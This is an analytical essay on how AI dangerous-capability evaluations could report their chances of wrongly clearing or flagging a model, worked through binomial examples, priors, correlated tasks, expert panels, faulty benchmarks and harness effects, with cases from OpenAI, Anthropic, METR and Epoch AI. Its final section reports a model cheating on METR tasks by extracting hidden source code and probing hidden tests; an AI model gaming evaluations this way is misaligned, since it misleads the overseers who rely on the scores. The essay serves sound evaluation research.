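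Whether a model passes a threshold can depend on the test setup, such as how many attempts it gets at each task. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing any task in a domain on a single attempt, and the threshold is a 50% success rate. If it gets ten independent attempts at each task and needs only one to succeed, its success rate is about 65%, so it fails with one attempt and passes with ten. If it instead always completes a tenth of the tasks and never completes the others, its success rate stays at 10% however many attempts it gets.

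Both figures are true scores, each for a different measurement procedure. Asking which one is the model's real capability would be the platonic reading of a true score again. The developer has to decide which procedure the threshold refers to.

Evaluators could either fix the prompt or let it vary. Brennan points out that fixing a condition makes a measurement more precise but narrows its interpretation. An index based on one prompt describes decisions made with that prompt. To cover a range of prompts, evaluators would have to run several and count the differences in results as error.

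An average over ordinary prompts is probably the wrong target for a dangerous capability, because someone trying to misuse the model would look for a prompt that works well. It makes more sense for evaluators to fix the best setup they can find, but they should choose it using tasks separate from the ones used for scoring. If five setups each have a true success rate of 50%, and luck affects each one independently, the highest of their five scores on 100 tasks will average about 56%.

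Statistical models can also separate the effect of the setup from that of the AI model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) fits a hierarchical model, which estimates effects at several levels together. These include each AI model's ability, the scaffold (the software that lets the AI model act in steps and use tools) and how wordy the tool descriptions are. Its predictions of success on individual tasks matched the observed results with an R² above 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match.

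### Reporting the error at each possible capability

Even after the evaluator has defined a replication and a true score, a single model provides no group to average over. Scores don't vary between examinees when there is only one, so reliability has no meaning and the Livingston and Lewis method can't use it to calculate an effective test length. Takayama and Shimizu explain that repeated queries may reduce the noise in one model's results but don't add independent respondents.

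The simplest solution is to report the conditional index at a range of true capabilities instead of averaging it. An AI evaluation with ten tasks drawn at random from a domain, a cut score of 7 and a true cutoff of 70% would have the same figures as the earlier ten-question test. It would wrongly flag a model with a true success rate of 60% in 38% of cases, and wrongly clear one with a true success rate of 80% in 12% of cases.

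The evaluator can calculate these figures before running the evaluation, without assuming anything about other models. The evaluator could then use them to require, for example, that the evaluation detect a model ten percentage points above the threshold at least 95% of the time.

Nobody knows which figure in the range applies to the model they have just tested. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the probability of a capability level given the score, but the conditional index gives the probability of a score given the capability level. The index also can't be high at every capability level, because a model right at the threshold always has a close to even chance of passing or failing.

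### Adding a prior

To get from the score to the capability, the evaluator needs a prior, which is a distribution of how likely each true capability seemed before the test. If the model succeeds on *x* tasks, *f*(*t*) is the prior and *q* is the true cutoff, then

chance of being at or above the threshold = ∫ Pr(*x* | *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* from *q* to 1, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1

For a model that the evaluator has cleared, this probability is the chance that the clearance is wrong. Guo mentions the same calculation as an option for people, but here the prior describes a single model instead of the distribution of ability in a group. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and the number of correct answers *x* on *n* items is binomial, the updated distribution is also beta, with parameters *a* + *x* and *b* + *n* − *x*.

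The prior matters a great deal when there are few tasks. The table shows the result for a model that succeeds on 6 of 10 tasks, when the cut score is 7 and the true cutoff is 0.7.

| Prior | *a* and *b* | Chance that the clearance is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expects a success rate of about 20% | 2 and 8 | 0.3% |
| Treats every success rate as equally likely | 1 and 1 | 21% |
| Expects a success rate of about 80% | 8 and 2 | 53% |

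A developer that chooses its own prior could therefore make almost any clearance near the cut look safe or unsafe. Fixing the prior before the test, preferably with someone outside the company, and reporting the result under several priors would be better. The choice of prior matters less when the test has more tasks.

AI researchers already use models of this kind for other purposes. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a hierarchical beta-binomial model to compare two AI models on three question-answering tasks. The prior reduces the extra variability from one task having few questions. *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies hierarchical Bayesian modelling to more complex evaluations, including those of agents. Either approach could produce the probability that a success rate is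 above a cutoff.

### Using earlier models as the group

Evaluators might instead treat previous AI models as the group of examinees. Several recent projects have fitted measurement models to enough AI systems to make this look feasible.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula very similar to the two-parameter item response model, but with whole benchmarks in place of questions. A model's score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and on a slope for each benchmark. This places models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The paper assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, and it shows cases where this assumption fails. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a multimodal one. A general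 capability score is therefore an unreliable basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold in one particular field.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used individual questions from eight benchmarks that test safety behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. It found that one number was not enough to describe a model and settled on three: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard of openly available models and compared six possible structures of ability. One of these, a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark, predicted held-out answers well.

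| Work | AI models | Material | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks | Average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, 0.81 for those with more than 40 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192, of which 134 for the three abilities | 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks | Three abilities explain 77% of the variance between models, one explains 47% |
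| Hardy and colleagues | More than 4,000 | Repeated samples of questions from six benchmarks | AUC of 0.95 on held-out answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |

Given a scale and a distribution of models along it, an evaluator could calculate accuracy with Rudner's or Lee's method, but the result would depend heavily on which models were in the group. In the earlier normal-curve example, the standard error was 0.40 and the cut was at the group's mean. If adding many much weaker and much stronger models raises the standard deviation of true ability from 1 to 3, accuracy rises from 0.879 to 0.958 even though the evaluation hasn't changed.

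The problem is worse when the capability is rare. If only 2 of 100 earlier models were really above a threshold, clearing all 100 without testing them would have an accuracy of 0.98 but miss both dangerous models.

### Related models and a moving frontier

A more basic objection is that AI models are not a random sample from any population. Hardy and colleagues describe many leaderboard entries as altered versions or mergers of a small number of base models. Treating these entries as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the largest families. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Models from different companies may also share training data.

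For example, if 100 models come from ten families of ten, and the abilities of any two models in the same family have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 models provide about as much information about average ability as 18 independent ones.

The newest model is also often more capable than every model in the group. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 was at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the frontier was rising by about 0.55 a year. If the trend continued, a frontier model released a year after GPT-5 would be at about 3.2, above every model they had measured, so an average over past models would be a poor description of it.

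Evaluators can partly address shared ancestry by including model families in the statistical model, or by resampling whole families when they calculate a standard error. Hardy and colleagues controlled for who submitted each model, among other things. They found that the relationship between a model's size and its raw scores varied a lot with the kind of entry (reliability 0.53), while the relationship between size and general ability was stable across these controls (reliability 0.97). Such controls help with false precision, but they don't make a convenience sample of models representative.

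When new models keep surpassing earlier ones, the best response is to use the earlier models only to help estimate how hard each task is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The evaluator can then report the conditional index for capabilities above any seen so far. The tasks must rank the new model in the same way as earlier ones, but it doesn't have to resemble the average earlier model.

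Small samples make even this difficult. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half at random and checked whether the 25 questions that seemed to discriminate best in one half still did so in the other. On one benchmark, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination, and 68% when the researchers added priors that rule out extreme values. They also warn that these questions may not stay informative for future models.

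The tasks that matter most for a new threshold are the hardest to calibrate. If no earlier model has solved a task, the data show only that it was too hard for those models, and its estimated difficulty can be almost anything above their level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to remove such questions. Ho and colleagues kept their newest benchmarks but suspect that the estimated difficulties of these benchmarks are too high, because few models have done well on them.

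An evaluator can also set a prior for the next model by extrapolating the trend in earlier models instead of using their distribution. Ho and colleagues tested something like this by fitting a line to frontier models up to September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line slightly underestimated the following year's models. The small error is encouraging because they chose that date as close to the worst case. Still, a prior that is too low understates the chance of a wrong clearance, so an evaluator using a trend should probably allow for some acceleration.

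## How would an AI evaluation state its chance of a wrong clearance or a wrong flag?

Suppose a developer tests a model once on each of 50 independent tasks. The capability threshold is a true success rate of 0.60, and the developer flags any model that succeeds on 30 tasks or more.

### Error rates before the test

If the model's true success rate is *t*, its chance of a flag is the binomial chance of 30 or more successes:

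*P*(flag | *t*) = Σ C(50, *x*) *t*ˣ (1 − *t*)⁵⁰⁻ˣ, summed over *x* from 30 to 50

C(50, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* tasks out of 50. Below the threshold, the result is the chance of a wrong flag. At or above it, the chance of a wrong clearance is 1 minus the result.

| True success rate | Chance of a flag | Chance of a wrong decision | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.101 | 0.101 (wrong flag) | 0.818 |
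| 0.55 | 0.286 | 0.286 (wrong flag) | 0.591 |
| 0.60 | 0.561 | 0.439 (wrong clearance) | 0.507 |
| 0.65 | 0.814 | 0.186 (wrong clearance) | 0.697 |
| 0.70 | 0.952 | 0.048 (wrong clearance) | 0.909 |

At a true rate of 0.65, for example, consistency is 0.814² + 0.186² = 0.697. If two teams each wrote 50 new tasks and tested this model on them, they would reach different decisions about 30% of the time.

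The developer can publish this table before testing any model. It would show that the evaluation has a 95% chance of flagging a model ten percentage points above the threshold, but almost a 20% chance of missing one five points above it.

### The chance of an error once the score is known

Now suppose the model succeeds on 27 tasks, so the developer clears it. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the updated distribution for the model's true success rate is a beta distribution with parameters 28 and 24. The area above 0.60 is 0.19, so the clearance has about a one in five chance of being wrong.

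The next table repeats the calculation for other scores and for the two other priors from the ten-task example.

| Successes out of 50 | Prior expecting about 20% | Every rate equally likely | Prior expecting about 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 29 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

With the third prior, a model that succeeds on 29 tasks is more likely than not to be above the threshold, but the rule still clears it. A developer who holds that prior should lower the cut score.

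The previous model's score can be a poor basis for the prior, because scores can change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test, in August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A prior centred on the first score would have been far too low for the second model.

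A confidence interval doesn't replace this calculation, because it doesn't give the probability that the model's capability is above the threshold. For 27 successes, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.68. This range includes the threshold of 0.60, so the test hasn't ruled out a capability above it.

We calculate the chance that a new set of tasks would reverse the clearance separately, by averaging the chance of a flag over the updated distribution. This gives 0.30 if every rate was equally likely beforehand. The simpler method of treating the observed 0.54 as the true rate gives 0.24, which is too low because it ignores the possibility that the true rate is higher. With the other two priors, the chance of a reversal is 0.13 or 0.48.

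### Tasks that resemble one another

The 50 tasks might fall into ten families of five, such as five tasks on each of ten kinds of software flaw. A model that is good at one task in a family is then likely to be good at the others.

Suppose results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. For a model with an overall success rate of 0.55, the success rates in different families would then have a standard deviation of 0.27, so rates of 0.28 in one family and 0.82 in another would be unremarkable. If *m* is the number of tasks per family and ρ the correlation,

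effective number of tasks = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] = 50 / [1 + 4 × 0.3] = 22.7

The score is therefore about as precise as one from 23 independent tasks. Livingston and Lewis's effective test length uses the same idea, but with the reliability of a group's scores instead of the correlation between tasks. The evaluator would need to estimate the correlation from earlier models' results on the same families or from how much the new model's results differ between families, and ten families would give only a rough estimate.

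A normal approximation gives the new error rates. At a true rate of 0.55, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 22.7) = 0.104. The dividing line between 29 and 30 successes is at 29.5/50 = 0.59, which is 0.38 standard errors above the true rate, so the chance of a wrong flag is 0.35. At a true rate of 0.65, the line is 0.60 standard errors below the true rate, so the chance of a wrong clearance is 0.27.

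The evaluation now catches a model at 0.70 only 87% of the time. To get back the precision of 50 independent tasks, the developer would need 110 tasks in 22 families. Adding tasks to the same ten families can't achieve this. With 110 tasks in ten families of 11, the effective number of tasks is only 27.5, and it never exceeds about 33 however many are added.

### What a report would contain

Readers need the assumptions as well as the results, so the table below reports both for the 50-task evaluation. It gives figures for independent tasks and for the ten families.

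| Item | Independent tasks | Ten families of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision rule | Flag at 30 or more successes; true cutoff 0.60 | Same |
| Task domain and setup | The kind of task, and the prompt, tools and attempts allowed | Same, plus how the evaluator chose the families |
| Tasks and runs | 50 tasks, one run each | 50 tasks, one run each; about 23 effective tasks |
| Wrong flags at true rates of 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.10 and 0.29 | 0.20 and 0.35 |
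| Wrong clearances at 0.65 and 0.70 | 0.19 and 0.05 | 0.27 and 0.13 |
| Prior | Every success rate equally likely | Same |
| Chance that the clearance is wrong, given 27 successes | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Chance that new tasks would reverse the decision | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The developer should fix everything except the last two rows before seeing the score, including the correlation it assumes between tasks.

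The decision rule has to cover how the evaluator scores runs that are hard to score. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, began measuring how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on its own choices in analysing the runs. If two reasonable scoring rules put a model on opposite sides of a threshold, a binomial error rate calculated under only one will make the decision look more certain than it is. The evaluator could report the whole table under both rules.

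### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Real decisions near a threshold rarely use a single cut score. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

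OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to internal evaluations and expert assessments, but it doesn't name a test or give a score or probability. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI put the chance that Astra was Critical at 5% or 50%.

The phrase does imply a cautious rule, which we can apply to the 50-task evaluation. Suppose the developer clears a model only if a model exactly at the threshold would score as low as it did, or lower, less than 5% of the time. A model at the threshold, with a true success rate of 0.60, gets 23 or fewer successes 3.1% of the time and 24 or fewer 5.7% of the time, so the developer can clear only models with 23 or fewer successes.

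| True success rate | Wrong decisions, flag at 30 | Wrong decisions, flag at 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.003 | 0.156 |
| 0.50 | 0.101 | 0.664 |
| 0.55 | 0.286 | 0.872 |
| 0.60 | 0.439 | 0.031 |
| 0.65 | 0.186 | 0.005 |

The cautious rule almost eliminates wrong clearances, but it also flags two-thirds of models with a true rate of 0.50. It flags the model with 27 successes, which the first rule cleared. Accepting more wrong flags to avoid wrong clearances may be reasonable if a flag only means stricter safeguards while testing continues. After its August announcement, OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.

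Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4. It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that calls for them, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI went further. Axios reported in December 2025 that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High, the level below Critical. Treating every model as flagged makes wrong clearances at that level impossible, but a flag then provides no information about the model.

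### OpenAI's designation of Astra

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives much more evidence than the August post. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built a newer version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Astra succeeded on it much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

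The 20 flaws all come from one program, so they are a single family of tasks. If their results had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much evidence about software in general as three independent tasks. OpenAI therefore needed evidence from other systems to support the word "many", and the expert tests provided some.

Unlike a benchmark score, a successful attack on a real system plainly shows that a model has a specific ability, such as breaking out of a browser's protections and running commands on the host computer, at least with that setup. It doesn't show how many other systems the model could attack. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. If a model at the threshold succeeds in 20% of attempts, ten independent attempts will all fail 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. A rule that flags a model after one verified success could therefore have almost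 no wrong flags but many wrong clearances, depending on how hard the experts tried.

The text of the announcement doesn't give a numerical cut score, an interval or an error rate for the designation. This matters less for a flag, since the company had already accepted the stricter safeguards. The chance of a wrong clearance would have been more useful for earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at High.

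OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the model refuses a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards. A capability benchmark with a fixed pass/fail cutoff could have an error curve in the same format.

### Anthropic's clearance of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is closer to the 50-task example because it reports clearances. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In the executive summary, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also concludes that the model is far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers, and that its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace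 of development.

The doubling is a numerical cutoff, but the summary doesn't give the measured acceleration or its error, so a reader can't tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.9. For CB-2, the summary gives reasons in words: Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold.

This makes the new clearance depend on the old one, so if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 for the same reason. To see how much the comparison could add in the 50-task example, suppose two successive models each succeed on 27 tasks, with the tasks drawn separately for each model. If their true success rates were identical, combining the results would lower the chance that both are above the threshold from 0.19 to 0.11. But if the second model is a little better than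 the first, combining the results understates the chance that the second model's clearance is wrong.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes more of the items in the proposed report. It defines CB-1 and CB-2 in words and sets numerical benchmarks for individual tests. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The 0.81 is so close to the benchmark that a reader would want to know how often a rerun would miss it. If the score were the proportion correct on 100 independent questions, a model with a true rate of 0.81 would miss the benchmark about 45% of the time.

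On a virology test with images, by contrast, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 against a benchmark of 0.221, the experts' average. Luck could not plausibly reverse that decision. Anthropic had also updated the software for this test, which provides a small check on repeatability. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. The order of the two models changed, but both stayed far above the benchmark.

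Anthropic reports 95% intervals for this test and for one on evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. It calls its overall CB-2 judgement somewhat uncertain. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of the model without refusal training scored within the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people. A developer that allows inconclusive results should say in advance when it will use that category and what safeguards will follow, because such a result could otherwise have the same effect as a clearance.

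| Document | Decision rule | Tests | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Critical level, defined in words | None named | "Cannot rule out" |
| OpenAI, 1 September | Same | ExploitBench, 20 recent flaws, expert-led attacks | No interval or error rate in the text |
| Anthropic, summary for Opus 5.5 | CB-1 and CB-2 in words; a 2× acceleration | Comparison with Mythos 5.1; internal measures | Verdicts in words |
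| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Same, plus numerical benchmarks for single tests | Automated tests, expert ratings, team exercise | 95% intervals on some tests; CB-2 verdict somewhat uncertain |

A rough range of probabilities would be more informative than a phrase such as "very unlikely", even if the range came entirely from judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the separate question of whether the company's models are misaligned, describes some possibilities in its section headings as "very unlikely" and others as "somewhat unlikely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 10%.

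### Why outside testing is not a second decision

Anthropic notes that external testing agreed with its conclusion about Opus 5.5's research ability. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026) describes testing the model on five tasks over ten business days. METR asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, or would do so with the new model. It did not set out to check whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

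METR's findings are useful evidence, but they aren't a parallel form. To estimate consistency, METR would have to apply Anthropic's decision rule to its own tasks and reach a verdict without knowing Anthropic's. Anthropic also reviewed METR's draft summary and could suggest edits, so the verdict to look for is the one METR reached before that review.

### When experts make the decision

The binomial formula works because the decision depends on one score. For CB-2, experts weigh many kinds of evidence, some of which conflict.

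In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, which suggests that the model can replace some expertise. But Anthropic also found that the model rarely had new ideas and made mistakes that only experts would catch, and decided that these weaknesses kept it below CB-2. The exercise could not have settled the matter alone, because even if specialists had no advantage, they would take the top two places out of five by luck one time in ten.

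Trials that compare people with and without AI need a different calculation, because the number of people limits their precision, however many times the model could answer. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Suppose each group has ten people and the threshold is an average improvement of one standard deviation in score. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.45 standard deviations. If the true improvement is 1.25 standard deviations, the trial will still show an improvement below the threshold about 29% of the time.

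A second panel is the closest equivalent to a second test form when a verdict is based on judgement. A developer could give two panels the same evidence and check whether they independently reach the same decision. One model gives only one agreement or disagreement, so the panels would need to judge many cases, such as evidence files on earlier models with the names removed.

Suppose the two panels judge the same 20 files. Both flag the same 6 and clear the same 10, and each flags 2 that the other clears. They agree on 16 of 20, so consistency is 0.80. Each panel flags 40% of the files, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 and kappa is 0.58. With only 20 files, the consistency figure has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Including files on obviously harmless models would raise consistency without showing anything about close cases.

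The consistency of an expert panel's decisions, like that of a test's, depends on the cutoff. Three chemists rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help with a weapon on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it a 0. Three people are far too few to estimate how experts in general would vote, but suppose two-thirds of a large pool would give a 3 and the rest a 0. If a panel of three from this pool flags the model when a majority gives at least a 3, it will do so 74% of the time, and two such panels will agree only 62% of the time. If a flag requires a 4, the level of a world-leading expert, every panel will clear the model, so any two will agree.

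Panels that share evidence can also agree with each other and be wrong because the evidence is misleading. Suppose the evidence points the wrong way in 10% of cases, and each panel reads it correctly 95% of the time. Two panels with the same evidence will agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. But each panel is right only when it reads good evidence correctly or misreads misleading evidence, which happens in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of cases. If each panel had evidence from a separate set of tests, they would agree in only 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of cases, because the evidence would sometimes mislead one panel and not the other.

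A survey of staff has the same limitation. The forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* argues that Anthropic's verdict on the autonomy of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. If all 16 people in such a survey said that a model was below the threshold, up to 17% of the staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence, assuming the 16 were a random sample of the staff and answered independently. Even a survey of all the staff would only measure opinion in the company. To estimate accuracy, a developer would have to include some cases where it already knows the right answer, perhaps from much longer studies of older models, and count how often respondents judge them correctly.

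## Which errors would the figure leave out?

The indices described so far count only random error, the luck that raises a score on one form of a test and lowers it on another. They use a person's average score over endless equivalent forms as the correct score. Systematic error, or bias, shifts the score in the same direction on every form. This shifts the average too, so the indices can't detect it.

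### A ten-point shortfall

In the earlier 50-task example, the threshold is 0.60 and a model is flagged if it has 30 or more successes. If a model were capable of a 0.65 success rate but averaged only 0.55 under test, the evaluation would wrongly clear it with probability 0.714, compared with 0.186 if it performed at its true capability.

An accuracy index would count those clearances as correct because the model's true score on this kind of test is 0.55. The developer would therefore report an accuracy of 0.714, even though it wrongly clears the model 71.4% of the time.

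Adding tasks makes the wrong clearance more certain.

| Tasks | Flag at | Chance of wrong clearance, no bias | Chance of wrong clearance, ten-point shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 120 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 300 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

This model would get the same pass/fail result on two independent 500-task tests 97% of the time, and that result would nearly always be wrong. A typical score of 275 out of 500 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.59, which excludes both the threshold and the true capability.

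If *t* is the true capability, *b* the bias and *n* the number of independent tasks, the average squared error of the score is

*b*² + (*t* + *b*)(1 − *t* − *b*) / *n*

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. Here *b* is −0.10, so the two terms are equal at about 25 tasks, and the bias term is larger beyond that. Going from 50 tasks to 500 lowers the typical error (the square root of the formula) only from 12.2 to 10.2 percentage points.

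### What a true master has mastered

Educational testers treat this problem, like the earlier one with the wordy maths test, as part of validity. Lathrop's link between accuracy and validity holds only if the test measures what it is meant to measure.

Rudner similarly warns that "true master" in his method means only that a person's true ability is above a cut score, which he calls arbitrary. The term doesn't mean that the person has mastered algebra, because algebra is a collection of skills and one number can't describe them all.

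The same applies to AI models with a success rate of 0.65. If half the tasks in a test are to find software flaws and half are to exploit them, one model could find every flaw but exploit only 30%, while another could succeed at 65% of each kind of task. The two have the same true score, but the second is much better at carrying out an attack. A pass/fail decision could therefore classify a model's score correctly and still misjudge how dangerous the model is.

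### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks based on real problems in open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code, and its solution counts only if it passes tests hidden from the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

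The auditors found serious faults in 82 (59.4%) of the tasks they audited. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details specific to one solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had various other faults. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never named, so many correct solutions failed. Rerunning a model wouldn't reveal this fault, because the tests would reject the same solution every time.

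The audit covered tasks that were hard for o3, so its 59.4% fault rate isn't an estimate for the whole set. But the 82 faulty tasks it found mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. If 16.4% of the tasks in our example were impossible to pass and the rest were unaffected, a model with a true capability of 0.65 would average 0.65 × 0.836 = 0.54. A ten-point shortfall is therefore realistic.

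OpenAI also found a bias in the other direction. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning contained details from the release notes of the software it was changing, including a parameter that the hidden tests required. All the frontier models OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, which suggests that those tasks were in their training data.

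OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. If all of those tasks rejected correct solutions, a true capability of 0.65 would be measured as 0.46.

Expert-written questions can have the same problem. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to a notice dated 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

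Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked similarly on the corrected version but all scored higher. Higher scores are expected, because a wrong answer key usually marks correct answers as failures and rarely does the reverse. The old version was therefore mostly reliable for deciding which model was better at mathematics, but not for checking a score against a fixed threshold. A bias that affects all models equally leaves their ranking unchanged, but it can change whether a model passes. Memorised solutions can distort rankings as well as pass/fail decisions, since some models may have memorised more than others.

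Evaluators can look for memorised answers by comparing scores on public or shared questions with scores on private ones, but this check has its own random error. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on Tiers 1–3 of the original version, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. On Tier 4, it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others.

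The Tiers 1–3 check compares 237 problems with 53, so the difference of ten percentage points has a standard error of about 7.5 points. This difference is weak evidence of memorisation, but the check also couldn't rule out a bias as large as the one in our example.

### The test set-up

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score depends partly on how few actions a model needs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that Astra's best score in September 2026 was 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with another.

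The first harness, Standard, works the same way for every company's models. A model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The second, Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. At the low reasoning setting, the gap was even wider (17.5% versus 98.0%).

A developer with an 80% threshold would clear Astra under one harness and flag it under the other. Repeating the test with either harness wouldn't show which decision was right. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to show what a model can do with its own company's tools.

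For a dangerous capability, the second question usually matters more, just as the best prompt matters more than an average one. The higher score also cost less to get, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so attackers wouldn't save money by using the weaker option.

OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

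Comparisons between models also go wrong if the harness changes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness, under which Astra scored 62.7%. That was still a large improvement, but part of the published gap came from the harness.

### How to score a run that cheats

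In June 2026, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. The 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

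| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. If a developer had set a threshold of 50 hours, the whole interval would be below it under the usual rule, so the clearance would look safe. But the estimate would be above the threshold under either of the other rules.

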